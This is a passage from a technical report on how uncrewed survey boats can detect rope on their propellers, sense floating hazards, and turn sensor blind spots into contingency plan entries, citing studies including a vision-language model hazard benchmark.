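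In the example, the rope adds 0.9 newton metres to the torque expected at 4.5 knots. Suppose waves make single readings vary with a standard deviation of 0.6 newton metres. An alarm threshold halfway between the clean and fouled values, 0.45 newton metres above the expected torque, would give a false alarm on about 23 per cent of readings from a clean propeller and miss the rope on about 23 per cent of readings from a fouled one. Averaging nine independent readings would cut both error rates to about 1.2 per cent.

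If the waves leave only one independent reading every ten seconds, averaging nine readings takes a minute and a half, during which the boat travels about 200 metres. The software would still raise a false alarm roughly every two hours when the propeller is clean. Averaging 25 readings would almost eliminate false alarms, but the boat would travel nearly 600 metres before the software could report a rope.

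Averaging does not remove a constant error. If the log reads a tenth of a knot too high, the software calculates an expected torque about 0.15 newton metres too low, which uses up a third of the threshold before any rope catches on the propeller. Varga also warns that a filter designed to suppress noise may suppress the fault too. The designer therefore has to specify the largest noise to expect and the smallest fault worth detecting, and judge the filter against both.

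The residual can also return to normal while a fault is still present. *MCE-based Direct FTC Method for Dynamic Positioning of Underwater Vehicles* (2025) uses a residual based on the vehicle's position and heading errors. This residual jumps when a thruster loses thrust, then falls as the control system compensates. Li and Kang (2025), in *Tracking Error Based Fault Tolerant Scheme for Marine Vehicles with Thruster Redundancy*, also use path-following error as their residual, which is simple because the control system already calculates it.

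The survey boat has the same weakness if its autopilot holds a set speed. When a rope slows the boat, the autopilot raises the shaft speed and the speed residual returns to zero. An operator who started watching the display a minute later would see the boat moving at the set speed. To detect the rope, the software must also check the shaft speed and torque needed to hold that speed.

### Deliberate tests

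A vessel can get more information from the same sensors by changing a command and comparing its own response with a model's prediction. Engineers call this active diagnosis. Readings under the new command act as extra measurements, provided the wind and current stay the same during the test. Active diagnosis is the self-check in level 4 of ACT's scale. ACT suggests that a boat might also sound five blasts on its whistle if it detects a loss of propulsion.

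Liu, Long and colleagues (2021), in *Active Fault Localization of Actuators on Torpedo-Shaped Autonomous Underwater Vehicles*, developed tests to distinguish between faults that produce the same signs. They simulated an underwater vehicle with one propeller and four rudders, one of which was bent. The estimated extra forces showed that a rudder was faulty but not which one. Moving the horizontal rudders by five degrees changed the extra vertical force. The extra sideways force stayed nearly constant when the vertical rudders moved by the same amount, so the fault had to be on a horizontal rudder. The method still worked with a current of one metre a second, measurement noise and 10 per cent errors in the vehicle's assumed inertia. They note that moving a faulty rudder can make the vehicle less stable.

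Stopping the motor reveals a fouled propeller more clearly than slowing it does. In the half-knot example, cutting the shaft speed by a fifth would lower the boat's GPS speed by 1.0 knot if a current had slowed it, and by about 0.9 knots if a rope had. Waves would easily hide that difference. With the motor stopped, a boat held back by a current would drift backwards at half a knot, while one slowed by rope in still water would stop. But a stopped boat can't steer, and its motor may stall when it restarts.

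An even better test is to turn the boat round. If a head current was slowing the boat, it becomes a following current on the opposite course and the boat makes 5.5 knots, whereas a boat with rope on its propeller makes 4.5 knots in both directions. A survey boat running parallel lines turns round anyway, so it can make this comparison with GPS alone. However, it has to finish a line first, which takes more than three minutes for a 500-metre line at 4.5 knots. The comparison also cancels the effect of wind less well than that of current, and it can't distinguish rope from hull growth, which also slows the boat in both directions. Nobody appears to have tested this method as a check for rope on a survey boat.

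Builders of small autonomous boats already use simpler rules. In *Automatic seaweed removal manoeuvre*, a thread on the forum of the open-source autopilot project ArduPilot, one participant describes code from a boat called SolarSurfer that starts a clearing routine when the boat suddenly loses speed and draws more electrical current. The routine lasts 70 seconds, with three eight-second bursts in each direction and pauses between them. Another participant, with about 400 hours of experience with one make of thruster, replies that reversing often fails to shed weed wrapped round the shaft. Strong water currents can also cause false alarms, according to the thread, as expected from the rank condition for a boat without a log.

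Another suggestion in the same discussion is to compare the speeds of the two motors on a twin-propeller boat while it runs straight ahead. Both propellers meet nearly the same wind and current, so a difference of a few hundred revolutions a minute points to a fault on one side. This is a simple way to cancel out the effects of wind and current, but it fails when both propellers catch the same net, as happened to the survey vessel in IMCA's report.

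### Experiments with real rope and net

The strongest experimental evidence on rope comes from vibration sensors. In *Unmanned Surface Vehicle Thruster Fault Diagnosis via Vibration Signal Wavelet Transform*, Cho, Park and colleagues (2024) tested an uncrewed boat at sea with thin rope, thicker rope or net on its starboard thruster. They also tested it with a healthy propeller and with blades broken by 7, 14 or 21 per cent of the propeller's radius.

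Rope caught on the propeller or a broken blade moves the propeller's centre of mass away from the shaft's axis. The resulting force is F = mrω², where m is the unbalanced mass, r is its distance from the axis and ω is the angular speed. This force shakes the hull once per revolution, and sensors inside the hull can measure the vibration without changes to the motor's wiring. In earlier tank tests, vibration was more sensitive to such faults than shaft speed, power consumption or supply voltage. Because the force is proportional to the square of shaft speed, halving the speed reduces it to a quarter, which makes faults harder to detect on slow survey lines.

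The boat accelerated its thruster from rest to full speed in ten seconds and slowed it again over the next ten. Cho and colleagues turned each of 1,436 sea recordings into an image showing how the vibration changed with time and frequency, then trained an image-recognition network to sort them into the seven conditions. Average accuracy was 98.6 per cent with a sensor on the upper deck and 99.1 per cent with one in the equipment container. Adding recordings made on land, which raised the number of categories to eleven, reduced accuracy to about 90 and 88 per cent respectively.

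These results show that a boat can recognise real rope and net from inside its hull, but not how often it would do so on a voyage. Only 13 per cent of the sea recordings came from a healthy propeller, whereas an operating boat has a healthy propeller nearly all the time, so overall accuracy doesn't show how often the network would misclassify a healthy propeller as fouled. All the simulated faults were on one thruster of one boat. The data also came from commanded speed sweeps, which made this a 20-second active test, and a boat holding a steady survey speed would produce different data. Naturally occurring entanglements interrupted the experiment, which shows that the hazard was present during the sea trials.

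Other teams have used sensors that many boats already carry. *Online Correlation Analysis and FCM-based Fault Detection of Current and Speed Signals* tracks the correlation between a thruster's motor current and shaft speed, which entanglement disturbs. On data from an entangled propeller, combining both signals gave a more accurate diagnosis than a method using a single signal. *Multi-Sensor Fault Diagnosis of Underwater Thruster Propeller Based on Deep Learning* combines motor current with sound, using data from healthy, half-broken and fully broken propellers and from propellers with silicon attached. Attached silicon is closer to fouling than a broken blade is, but it doesn't tighten round the shaft as rope does.

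### Experiments with simulated faults

Real rope can damage the equipment, so many researchers imitate its effect in software. *Safe Autonomy for Uncrewed Surface Vehicles Using Adaptive Control and Reachability Analysis* (2024) lists a line around the propeller among the causes of thruster failure on the Heron, a small surface vehicle. To avoid permanent damage, the experimenters simulated failure by altering the commands sent to the motor. This reproduces the lost thrust but not the load that a rope puts on the motor. A motor draws less current when its command is reduced, but usually draws more when a rope resists its rotation. A detector that passes such a trial may therefore still misread the motor current when a real rope is caught in the propeller.

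Panetsos and Kyriakopoulos (2026), in *Fault Diagnosis for Underwater Vehicles using Moving Horizon Estimation and Gaussian Processes*, also studied lost thrust without any fouling. They tested a VideoRay Defender, an underwater vehicle with seven thrusters, in a laboratory tank 6.3 metres long. Their software estimates the total force on the vehicle that its basic model doesn't account for. A second model, trained on more than 100,000 samples from fault-free running, predicts what this force would normally be for the vehicle's current motion, with an uncertainty. The residual is the difference between the estimated and predicted forces. For each horizontal thruster, the software then compares how well "no fault" and "this thruster has lost thrust" fit the last three seconds of data.

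The software found the faulty thruster in all five runs, in which a thruster lost between half and all of its thrust. In one run, detection took about two seconds. The most useful result for planners is that when Panetsos and Kyriakopoulos left out the learned model, the signals for several thrusters crossed the alarm threshold before any fault occurred. A higher threshold wouldn't have solved this, because the false signals were about as large as the real ones.

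In the tank, a camera tracked a board of markers on the bottom, which gave the vehicle a far more accurate position estimate than it would normally have at sea. Panetsos and Kyriakopoulos also assumed that outside disturbances were negligible and left larger ones to future work. For a survey boat, most of the difficulty is distinguishing the effects of a rope on the propeller from those of wind and tide, so a two-second detection time in still water is a poor guide to how long the boat would need.

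A broader approach uses a digital twin, a model that runs alongside a real vessel and follows its state using live data. Isaku, Sartaj and Ali (2025), in *Digital Twin-based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Autonomous Vessels*, trained one only on normal behaviour, so it needs no examples of faults. One network predicts the vessel's motion up to 60 seconds ahead, and another flags predicted motion that is unlike the training data. They tested it on five simulated vessels, from a container ship to a small survey craft, and its detection scores reached 99 per cent on several of them.

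The disturbances in Isaku and colleagues' simulations were sensor noise, shifted rudder angles and sudden increases in ocean current, not a fouled propeller. The twin is supposed to flag an unusual current as abnormal. An operator can therefore learn from its alarm that the boat is behaving strangely, but even if the twin also responds to rope, the operator won't know whether rope or current set off the alarm.

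The table compares the four works with the clearest results. The trials measured different things, so their percentages don't form a ranking.

| Work | Vessel | Fault or disturbance | Data used | Result | False alarms and delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cho and colleagues | Uncrewed boat at sea | Real rope, net and broken blades | Two hull vibration sensors | 98.6% and 99.1% accuracy | No false-alarm rate; each recording lasts 20 seconds |
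| Panetsos and Kyriakopoulos | Underwater vehicle in a tank | Injected loss of thrust | Position, heading and speed | Correct thruster in five runs out of five | False alarms without the learned model; about 2 seconds in one run |
| Liu and colleagues | Simulated underwater vehicle | Bent rudder | Estimated forces | Correct pair of rudders | Force estimates took about 3 seconds to settle |
| Isaku and colleagues | Five simulated vessels | Sensor noise, rudder shifts and ocean currents | Motion and control data | Scores of up to 99% | Predicts up to 60 seconds ahead |

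Only the first row involves anything wrapped round a propeller. A tank trial could fill part of this gap without risking a boat at sea. In *Experimental Assessment of Entanglement for an Unmanned Underwater Vehicle*, Irgens (2020) ran a three-bladed propeller through artificial kelp and eelgrass in a tow tank. She studied entanglement, not its detection, but a similar tank could produce repeatable fouling for testing a detector.

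### Monitoring slow growth

An operator can detect marine growth by comparing a ship's shaft power and speed through the water with figures from when the hull and propeller were clean. Shaft power is 2πnQ, where n is the shaft speed in revolutions per second and Q is the torque. The operator must first correct the readings for wind, waves and load.

*Physics-guided Neural Network-based Shaft Power Prediction for Vessels* (2025) cites work that uses four machine-learning methods to predict shaft power while accounting for fouling, and another model in which growth increases a ship's resistance over time. It also notes that hull cleaning and dry-docking significantly change fuel consumption. These models predict power or resistance, which is useful for scheduling a cleaning, but they are not alarms for a rope that has just caught on the propeller.

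Power and speed alone don't show whether the growth is on the hull or the propeller. The half-knot example suggests a way to tell, since of the two, only propeller growth makes the propeller's torque abnormal for its speed. The software also needs a new baseline after every clean. If it keeps the old one, a newly cleaned propeller's torque will be below the baseline, and a light rope could raise it without triggering an alarm.

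### What another sensor would add

A fault that fails the rank condition cannot be detected with the present sensors. A new sensor adds a row to the matrices and may make the fault detectable, so a company can check the condition with the added row before buying the sensor. *Structural Systems Theory* (2020), a survey of research on how a system's structure limits what people can control or observe, includes work on where to place sensors so that engineers can isolate faults despite disturbances.

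Engineers sometimes call a fault "undetectable in principle" when they mean only that it can't be detected from the data they have, which is a much weaker claim. *MCE-based Direct FTC Method for Dynamic Positioning of Underwater Vehicles* states that a simultaneous fault in three thrusters is in principle impossible to distinguish from a fault in the remaining one, and that other estimation methods would probably have difficulty too. But those methods would use the same data. Measuring the electrical current in each motor would provide new data, and might well show which thrusters had failed.

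Some conditions do not affect any measurement of the boat's performance. A loose rope drifting beside the blades changes neither thrust nor torque until it touches them. These methods also cannot detect rope on a stopped propeller, because the lost thrust depends on how much thrust the software has ordered, which is none when the motor is off. A boat waiting with its motor off may therefore set off with rope already on its propeller. Only a sensor that observes the rope itself could help in these cases.

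| Added sensor | What it helps to separate | Costs and weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Speed log | Current from a real loss of speed through the water | Needs a place on the hull in clean flow; weed and growth can make it misread |
| Torque sensor on the shaft | Propeller load from electrical faults in the motor | Hard to fit to a small sealed thruster; still includes some friction |
| Vibration sensor in the hull | An unbalanced propeller from wind and tide | Cheap to add, but needs training data from that boat; weak at low shaft speed |
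| Thrust sensor on the motor mount | Lost thrust from added resistance | Adds a part that carries load and corrodes; waves disturb the reading |
| Underwater camera | Rope from growth or a broken blade | Needs clear water, light, a clean lens and a way to send or interpret the picture |

Cho and colleagues prefer measuring vibration partly because it is cheaper, since measuring shaft speed or power on a finished boat can mean altering its wiring. The saving is smaller if the boat's motor controller already reports current and revolutions, because the only extra expense may then be software.

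The camera is the only sensor in the table that could show rope directly. *An interpretable approach to automating the assessment of biofouling in video footage* (2025) applies image recognition to underwater video, but it assesses marine growth, not rope on a working propeller. Bubbles and motion blur hide a propeller turning 15 times a second, and murky water can hide a stationary one. The radio link may also be slow. At 20 kilobits a second, a 100-kilobyte picture takes 40 seconds to send, and continuous video is impractical.

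A camera is therefore better for confirming suspected fouling than for continuous monitoring. If the torque residual passed its threshold, the boat could stop its motor where it had room to drift, let the bubbles clear and send a single picture. This could show whether rope was the cause, but if the picture was cloudy, the operator would be no more certain and the boat would have drifted closer to the rocks.

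## Hazards around the vessel that its sensors miss

A boat that detects floating rope early enough can steer round it and avoid having to diagnose a fouled propeller. But engineers developed most marine sensors to find ships, land and the seabed. Rope is hard to detect because it lies almost flat on the water and reflects very little. Swimmers, drifting timber, small boats and pot buoys (the floats that mark crab and lobster pots) can be nearly as hard to detect. Fog and darkness make all of these harder to detect. Even when a sensor detects an object, the software may not recognise what it means.

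### Radar and AIS

Radar sends out radio pulses and measures the direction and delay of their echoes. It works in the dark and in most weather, and it reaches much further than cameras or lidar. *ASVSim (AirSim for Surface Vehicles)* (2025), which describes a simulator for autonomous vessels, gives a range of 69 nautical miles for one marine unit. That range is of little use to a small boat, because with the antenna two metres above the water, the Earth's curve would hide anything lower than about 900 metres at that distance.

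At short range, the strength of the echo matters more than the horizon. Echo strength is proportional to σ/R⁴, where R is the distance and σ is the object's radar cross-section, a measure of how strongly it reflects radio waves, so detection range varies with the fourth root of σ. If a ship has a cross-section of 1,000 square metres and a pot buoy has one of 0.1, a radar that detects the ship at 10 nautical miles would detect the buoy at one. Even this is optimistic, because waves also return echoes, and a filter that removes them may also remove the buoy's.

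Radar cannot detect anything underwater, and it has a blind zone close to the antenna. *Maritime situational awareness using adaptive multi-sensor management under hazy conditions* (Prasad, Prasath and colleagues, 2017) puts this zone at a few kilometres. That looks far too large for a small boat's radar, where tens of metres is more usual. Car radar can cover the nearest water. According to *Near-Range Environmental Perception for Inland Waterway Vessels* (2024), it works from a few centimetres to 200 metres, even in difficult weather, but gives a sparser picture than lidar.

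An automatic identification system (AIS) receiver picks up radio messages in which other vessels report their identity, position, course and speed. SOLAS requires AIS on passenger ships, on other ships of at least 300 gross tonnage on international voyages, and on cargo ships of at least 500 gross tonnage not on international voyages. Prasad and colleagues therefore go too far in describing it as compulsory on all commercial vessels. Some countries require it on more vessels than SOLAS does, but many small fishing boats, yachts and kayaks carry no AIS. Prasad and colleagues would give AIS data the highest weight because they consider it extremely reliable. That may be reasonable for vessels that transmit, but an empty AIS display is poor evidence that no vessels are nearby.

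### Cameras, lidar and sonar

Cameras can detect objects that reflect little radio energy, but small objects cover only a few pixels even at short range. *ABOShips* (2021) is a collection of labelled images taken from a sightseeing boat in Turku, Finland, with a camera whose images were 1,920 pixels wide and covered 65 degrees. In such an image, a pot buoy 30 centimetres wide covers about five pixels at 100 metres and fewer than two at 300. A rope two centimetres thick would be about three pixels wide at 10 metres, a distance the survey boat covers in five seconds at four knots.

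Weather also interferes with the software that separates objects from the water. *Unidentified Floating Object detection in maritime environment using dictionary learning* (2020) lists heavy rain, fog, passing clouds and camera shake among the causes of false detections. Infrared cameras help with some of this. *Video Processing from Electro-optical Sensors for Object Detection and Tracking* (2016), a survey of camera methods, reports that they have a longer range than ordinary cameras and make the sea look calmer, but have poorer optics. A thermal camera, which measures emitted heat, may show a swimmer's head at night, but it is less likely to show a rope at the same temperature as the water.

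Lidar times the reflections of laser pulses and can map nearby objects in detail. The unit on the Turku boat had a stated range of 300 metres, but small objects can fall between its beams at much shorter distances. Beams spaced a quarter of a degree apart would be 44 centimetres apart at 100 metres, so a pot buoy could sit between two of them. Most of the light that hits the water never returns to the sensor, and a rope or a swimmer has very little above the surface to reflect it.

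Sonar uses sound to detect objects under water. The 2016 survey gives it a range of about a kilometre but rates it poorly for objects with a small acoustic signature, such as small boats, debris and growlers (low pieces of floating ice). The survey boat would also need a second, forward-facing sonar to search for these objects.

The table applies these limits to five hazards in daylight and light wind. Its entries are inferences from how the sensors work, not measured detection rates.

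| Hazard | Radar | AIS | Camera | Lidar | Forward-looking sonar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kayak without AIS | Weak echo | Nothing | Usually clear | Clear at short range | Weak echo |
| Swimmer | Very weak echo | Nothing | A head a few pixels wide | Very close only | Weak echo |
| Half-submerged timber | Weak echo from the part above water | Nothing | Dark and low, easily lost among waves | Part above water only | Possible |
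| Pot buoy | Weak echo, easily lost among waves | Nothing | A few pixels at 100 metres | Short range only | Weak echo |
| Floating rope or net | Probably nothing | Nothing | Last few metres, unless floats mark it | Unlikely | Net possible, thin rope unlikely |

### Conditions that degrade several sensors at once

Adding sensors helps most when they fail at different times. Suppose radar, a camera and lidar each miss a pot buoy 10 per cent of the time in clear weather, independently. All three would miss it at once one time in a thousand. Suppose also that in fog the camera and lidar always miss it and the radar misses it 90 per cent of the time. If the boat spends 5 per cent of its hours in fog, all three sensors miss the buoy about 4.6 per cent of the time overall, and nearly all of those misses happen in fog. A designer who multiplied the three sensors' average miss rates would expect all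 three to miss it only 0.3 per cent of the time.

Prasad and colleagues propose software that adjusts how much it relies on each sensor as the weather changes. In haze, it would rely on ordinary cameras for the first few metres, infrared cameras out to a few kilometres and radar beyond that. Their evidence is a pair of photographs from Singapore in September 2015, when visibility was about five kilometres. A near-infrared camera showed vessels that an ordinary camera missed completely. But they did not test the whole system, and the result may not carry over to fog. Near-infrared light passes through the fine particles in haze more easily than visible light, but fog droplets are large enough to scatter both, as well as lidar's laser light. Fog can therefore disable ordinary cameras, near-infrared cameras and lidar together.

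In rough water, waves add false echoes to the radar, shake the camera and hide low objects from every sensor on the mast, while spray can wet the camera lens and the lidar window at the same time. Radar and lidar still work in the dark, but the ordinary camera, which offers the best chance of detecting a rope, does not. The survey vessel that caught nets in both propellers was operating at night.

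Combining sensors can also remove a correct detection. A system that requires sensors to agree would discard a kayak that appears only on camera. The system that Prasad and colleagues propose matches objects across radar, AIS, sonar and cameras, then sorts unmatched objects into likely false alarms, small objects that the other sensors could have missed, and fixed structures. It should classify the kayak as a small object, but it cannot classify a kayak that no sensor detects.

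A different viewpoint may help more than another sensor on the same mast. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) mentions small drones that scan the water ahead of a ship. A drone looking down could show the length of a floating rope that a low camera sees edge-on, though wind and fog would often ground the drone when it was most needed.

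### Objects detected but not understood

A better sensor won't help if the software discards or misreads what the current one detects. *Near-Shore Mapping for Detection and Tracking of Vessels* (2025) gives the example of an autonomous ferry that uses lidar to map the fixed objects in a harbour so it can ignore them when looking for moving vessels. If a kayak is lying still beside the dock during the mapping, the software may record it as part of the dock. The software may then fail to track the kayak when it sets off into the ferry's path, even though the laser pulses still reach it. The paper proposes using camera images to identify objects that could move and leave them out of the map.

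*Unidentified Floating Object detection in maritime environment using dictionary learning* avoids classification errors by treating every floating object as an obstacle. This works for a log, which the vessel only has to steer around. But a pot buoy's rope may stretch along the surface, and a diver-down flag means there may be people underwater nearby, so a vessel that avoids only the buoy or flag could still pass over the rope or a diver.

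### The NTNU and Stanford study

Vision-language models, which interpret images and text together, might recognise what such objects mean. Christensen, Tufte and colleagues tested 21 combinations of models and settings on this problem in *Foundation models on the bridge*, a December 2025 study from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) and Stanford University.

After an alert, the system takes one image from a forward camera and draws up to 15 short, numbered paths across open water. The model describes the hazard, explains why it matters and chooses a path or tells the boat to hold position. The boat then moves at one knot until the operator takes over.

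The test used 40 scenes from a sheltered harbour, ten each showing diver flags, people in the water, fires and warning signs. The flags and people were real, while an image-generation model added the fires and signs to real photographs. Half of each answer's score was for identifying the hazard, a quarter for explaining the danger and a quarter for proposing a safe action. The table shows the scores, out of 1, for two OpenAI models, one of them set to reason at length before answering.

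| Scenes | GPT-4.1: score and time | GPT-5, high reasoning: score and time |
|---|---|---|
| All 40 | 0.83 in 5.7 seconds | 0.87 in 59 seconds |
| Diver flag | 0.53 in 5.7 seconds | 0.62 in 68 seconds |
| Person in the water | 0.90 in 5.6 seconds | 0.91 in 56 seconds |
| Fire | 0.96 in 5.9 seconds | 0.96 in 61 seconds |
| Warning sign | 0.93 in 5.7 seconds | 0.98 in 53 seconds |

The models had a serious weakness with diver flags that their overall scores don't show. No model scored above 0.62 on them, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.07. An answer that mentioned only a generic marker could earn half the points for identifying the hazard, so even a score of 0.62 doesn't mean that the model recognised 62 per cent of the flags. Models often mistook the flag for an ordinary buoy or gave general advice, such as slowing down, without recognising the danger. Christensen and colleagues suggest that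 the models' training data may contain few diver flags, and note that their own flag was on an unusual blue buoy.

The scores also came from a language model, a version of GPT-5, which compared each answer with a description written by people. GPT-5 models took most of the top places. The scoring model wasn't shown which company's model had written each answer, but it may still have given higher scores to answers that resembled its own.

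Choosing a safe path was harder than describing the scene. At least 11 people rated the paths in each scene, and a path counted as acceptable if 60 per cent of them agreed. The best model, GPT-5 with low reasoning, chose an acceptable path in 27 of the 40 scenes, using a majority vote over three calls of about 16 seconds each. Always taking the path furthest to starboard was acceptable in 20 scenes, and holding position was acceptable in 18. GPT-5's advantage over the starboard rule is uncertain because the sample is small and GPT-5 was the best of 21 candidates on the same scenes. In the ten scenes with diver flags, GPT-5's choice was acceptable in six and the starboard rule's in seven, though the raters never preferred the rule's choice. GPT-4.1, the fast model in the table, chose an acceptable path in one of the ten.

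The fire scenes gave more encouraging results in simulation. After a minute at one knot, the model's choices had moved the boat an average of 3.5 metres further from the fire, while keeping its course would have brought it 4.3 metres closer. Individual results ranged from 0.9 metres closer to 19.5 metres further away.

Christensen and colleagues also made five runs on the water with a five-metre research boat and a diver flag. The model took about 30 seconds to respond, and in every run the operator took control and brought the boat safely to a dock. A person raised each alert by hand, so the runs showed that the handover worked but did not test whether the boat could detect the flag. The method assumes the boat starts from rest, but at four knots the survey boat would travel about 60 metres before the model responded. If the model fails to respond, the system holds position, which needs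 a working propeller.

A separate test covered the automatic alert. A vision-language model summarised each image in a sentence, and software compared the sentence with those from 1,000 ordinary scenes. The software flagged all ten artificial hazards, including a burning dock and floating containers, and about 4 per cent of 100 ordinary images. With only ten hazards, the true detection rate could plausibly be as low as 72 per cent. The false alarms are a bigger problem. The system checks an image every one or two seconds, so a 4 per cent rate would mean a false alert every 25 to 50 seconds on average, although the alerts would probably come in clusters because consecutive images are similar.

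None of these tests covered night, glare, rain or spray, and the system can't respond to anything outside the forward camera's view. The results therefore show how well a model interprets a usable picture. A better model might recognise more flags, but it couldn't detect a rope too thin for the camera to resolve.

The models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, and nobody appears to have published results for newer ones on the same 40 scenes. *WaterVideoQA* (2026) presents a separate question-answering benchmark for autonomous surface vessels, so its scores would not show whether models have improved on these hazards. *LLM-VLM Fusion Framework for Autonomous Maritime Port Inspection* (2026) tested small vision-language models on port scenes, and one of them, Florence-2, scored up to 75 per cent in simulation but under 55 per cent in real conditions. The task was different, but the drop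 is a reason for caution about results from the artificially edited fires and signs.

### Writing a blind spot as a condition

A boat can often report that it is in conditions where it would fail to detect a buoy. Prasad and colleagues include light and airborne-particle sensors in their design because both help indicate visibility. A clock and an almanac are enough to tell when it will be dark. The planner can then state the limit as a fact about the sensor, such as "after sunset, the forward camera does not detect pot buoys in time".

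*Modelling Maritime SAR Effective Sweep Widths for Helicopters in VDM* (2023) describes software that simulates helicopter searches. The software counts any object beyond the horizon as undetected, then checks the visibility. It scatters simulated objects across a grid and records the percentage detected at each distance to the side of the flight path. A survey company could similarly test a real pot buoy by recording how far away the camera detects it in different light and waves.

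The company would then compare that distance with the distance the boat needs to react and stop. At four knots, a boat that takes five seconds to react and 10 metres to stop must detect the buoy at least 20 metres ahead. If the camera detects it at 40 metres at noon but only 15 at dusk, the company would add dusk to the list of conditions. A standard visibility report can't replace this trial, because it gives the distance at which someone can make out a large object, not a small float among waves.

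Location matters as well as visibility. As an invented example, suppose a fishing ground has five pot buoys per square kilometre, and a boat sweeps a strip two metres wide along 20 kilometres of survey lines, so that an average of 0.2 buoys lie in its path. If the camera misses 10 per cent of them by day and 90 per cent at night, the boat would hit an average of 0.02 buoys per daytime survey and 0.18 per night survey. A planner should consider the fishing area and the time of day together, because the same night survey might carry little risk outside the fishing ground.

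The table gives examples for the survey boat.

| Hazard the sensors may miss | Condition known in advance | Source of the information |
|---|---|---|
| Pot buoy or rope in the dark | Sunset to sunrise | Clock and almanac |
| Small craft in fog | Visibility below the distance found in trials | Forecast or visibility sensor |
| Swimmer or half-submerged timber among waves | Waves above the height found in trials | Forecast or the boat's motion sensor |
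| Nets and pot lines | Fishing ground in season | Charts, local notices and fishing crews |
| Kayaks and divers | Water near a marina, beach or dive site | Chart and calendar |

Such conditions are approximate. A boat in a fishing ground at night will usually meet nothing, so a broad condition can use up many hours of work. It can also miss the hazard, because a lost net may drift for miles beyond the fishing ground where the planner expected it. Limits based on light, visibility and waves still apply outside the fishing ground, because they are based on what the boat's sensors can detect and don't require anyone to know where the net is.

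## How an information gap becomes an entry in the contingency plan

Once a company knows what its boat's sensors will miss, and in which conditions, it can write an instruction for each gap. The instruction must tell the operator when to act without waiting for an alarm, because some gaps won't trigger one. Published plans for uncrewed vessels help only partly, since they mostly describe what to do after somebody has noticed an emergency.

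### Published plans list events

Maritime UK, a British industry body, published a blank planning form with version 4 of its voluntary code for autonomous vessels. Its box for emergency actions lists loss of control signal, loss of propulsion, loss of steering, sensor failure, collision, fire and many other events. The form also has spaces for a communications schedule, contact details for outside help and the name of whoever has control during recovery. The code's eighth version, the Society of Maritime Industries' *MASS UK Industry Conduct Principles and Code of Practice* (2024), is mainly for vessels under 24 metres, such as the survey boat.

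The form's closest item to an information gap is "sensor failure", but that means a sensor has stopped working. It doesn't cover the survey boat's case, in which rope winds round the propeller while every sensor is working.

Australian rules follow the same pattern. The Australian Maritime Safety Authority's (AMSA) *Emergency plans* gives a minimum list of emergencies for domestic commercial vessels, including fire, loss of steering, collision, grounding, adverse weather and an incapacitated master. AMSA regulates Australian autonomous vessels operating domestically as domestic commercial vessels, though some smaller vessels qualify for simpler requirements. The list doesn't name loss of propulsion, but AMSA's *Operational and emergency procedures* (2024) includes a worked example of it for a 6.5-metre workboat. AMSA tells owners to assess the risks before writing the procedures, and a list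 of information gaps could inform that assessment.

The European Defence Agency's *Best Practice Guide for Unmanned Maritime Systems Handling, Operations, Design and Regulations* (2022) lists risks under 32 headings, including equipment failure, communication loss and a controller's workload. Most of the 32 headings also describe events.

A manufacturer's manual comes closer to what the survey company needs. VideoRay's *Emergency Response to Loss of Control* (2022), written for a small underwater vehicle, starts from the suspicion that the vehicle isn't responding properly. It lists four possible causes, which are a broken or lost propeller, an obstructed propeller, a failed thruster and a faulty joystick. Running the vehicle with a jammed propeller can damage the motor or electronics, so VideoRay recommends recovering it by hand. The operator can therefore act before knowing the cause, but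 still has to notice a symptom first, and can't recover a survey boat by hand from several miles away.

### Eight parts of an entry

An entry that starts from an information gap needs more than an event and a response. The eight fields proposed below draw on these forms, but no regulator prescribes them as a set.

| Field | What the planner writes | A mistake to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Task | What the boat is doing, in one phase of the voyage | "Propulsion", which covers every phase |
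| Gap | The question that no sensor answers, and the nearest reading | Naming the fault but not the readings that would still look normal |
| Consequence | What happens if nobody acts, and how quickly | Stopping at "loss of thrust" when the danger is the rocks |
| Trigger | The condition that starts the response | A word such as "suspected", which nobody can test |
| Who decides | One role, or the software | "The team" |
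| Action | The first steps, and what must be true before work resumes | A step that relies on the suspect part |
| Time allowed | How long before the next step happens regardless | Starting the clock when the operator looks, not when the alert goes out |
| If nobody answers | What the software aboard does by itself | Another message to the same person |

The last field matters more on an uncrewed boat than on a crewed one. AMSA's item about an incapacitated master depends on someone else aboard noticing. An operator ashore may be away from the desk or busy with another alarm, or the radio link may have failed and blocked the alert. The instruction for what to do when no one responds therefore has to be stored on the boat, so that it still runs without the link.

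### Six ways to respond to a gap

The company has to choose what kind of response the gap needs before it fills in the action. The table gives examples for rope on the propeller and for a pot buoy that the camera cannot detect after dark.

| Response | Rope on the propeller | Pot buoy after dark | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a sensor | Underwater camera | Thermal camera | The new sensor has gaps of its own |
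| Infer the condition | Compare torque with speed through the water | Use charts and notices to estimate where pots lie | Other causes can give the same answer |
| Restrict the operation | Stay well clear of downwind shores | Leave the fishing ground by sunset | Costs working hours and survey area |
| Schedule a human check | Compare the boat's speed in opposite directions | Have a crewed boat look over the area before dusk | The gap reopens after the check |
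| Hand over before exposure | Tow the boat across a weed-filled harbour entrance | Let an escort boat keep the lookout | Requires a person with better information |
| Accept the risk | Work in open water with a recovery boat close by | Cross an area with no recorded pots | The judgement may go out of date |

IMO expects designers to eliminate hazards through inherently safe design where they can, and to mitigate the rest. Once the boat is built, an operator can usually come closest to eliminating a hazard by restricting the operation. Experiments can help set the limits. In her tow-tank tests with artificial vegetation, Irgens varied plant density, propeller speed and vehicle speed, and identified conditions that made entanglement more or less likely. Similar tests might help a company decide how fast to run through weed, though results from a single underwater vehicle and imitation plants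 wouldn't transfer directly to rope or to a surface boat.

A handover helps only when the human knows or can do something that the software can't. An operator who takes the helm at dusk still has only the boat's dark camera picture, so dealing with the pot buoy requires someone on the scene. The remote operator can still decide better than the software whether the boat should be there at all.

Accepting a risk is reasonable when the consequences are small, but it shouldn't happen by default. After an uncrewed survey vessel capsized, CHIRP asked whether the vessel's owners had accepted a higher risk simply because nobody was aboard. The entry for an accepted risk should name the person who accepted it and the conditions under which the risk is no longer accepted. It should also include an action, because someone will still have to respond if the motor stops.

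### Four kinds of trigger

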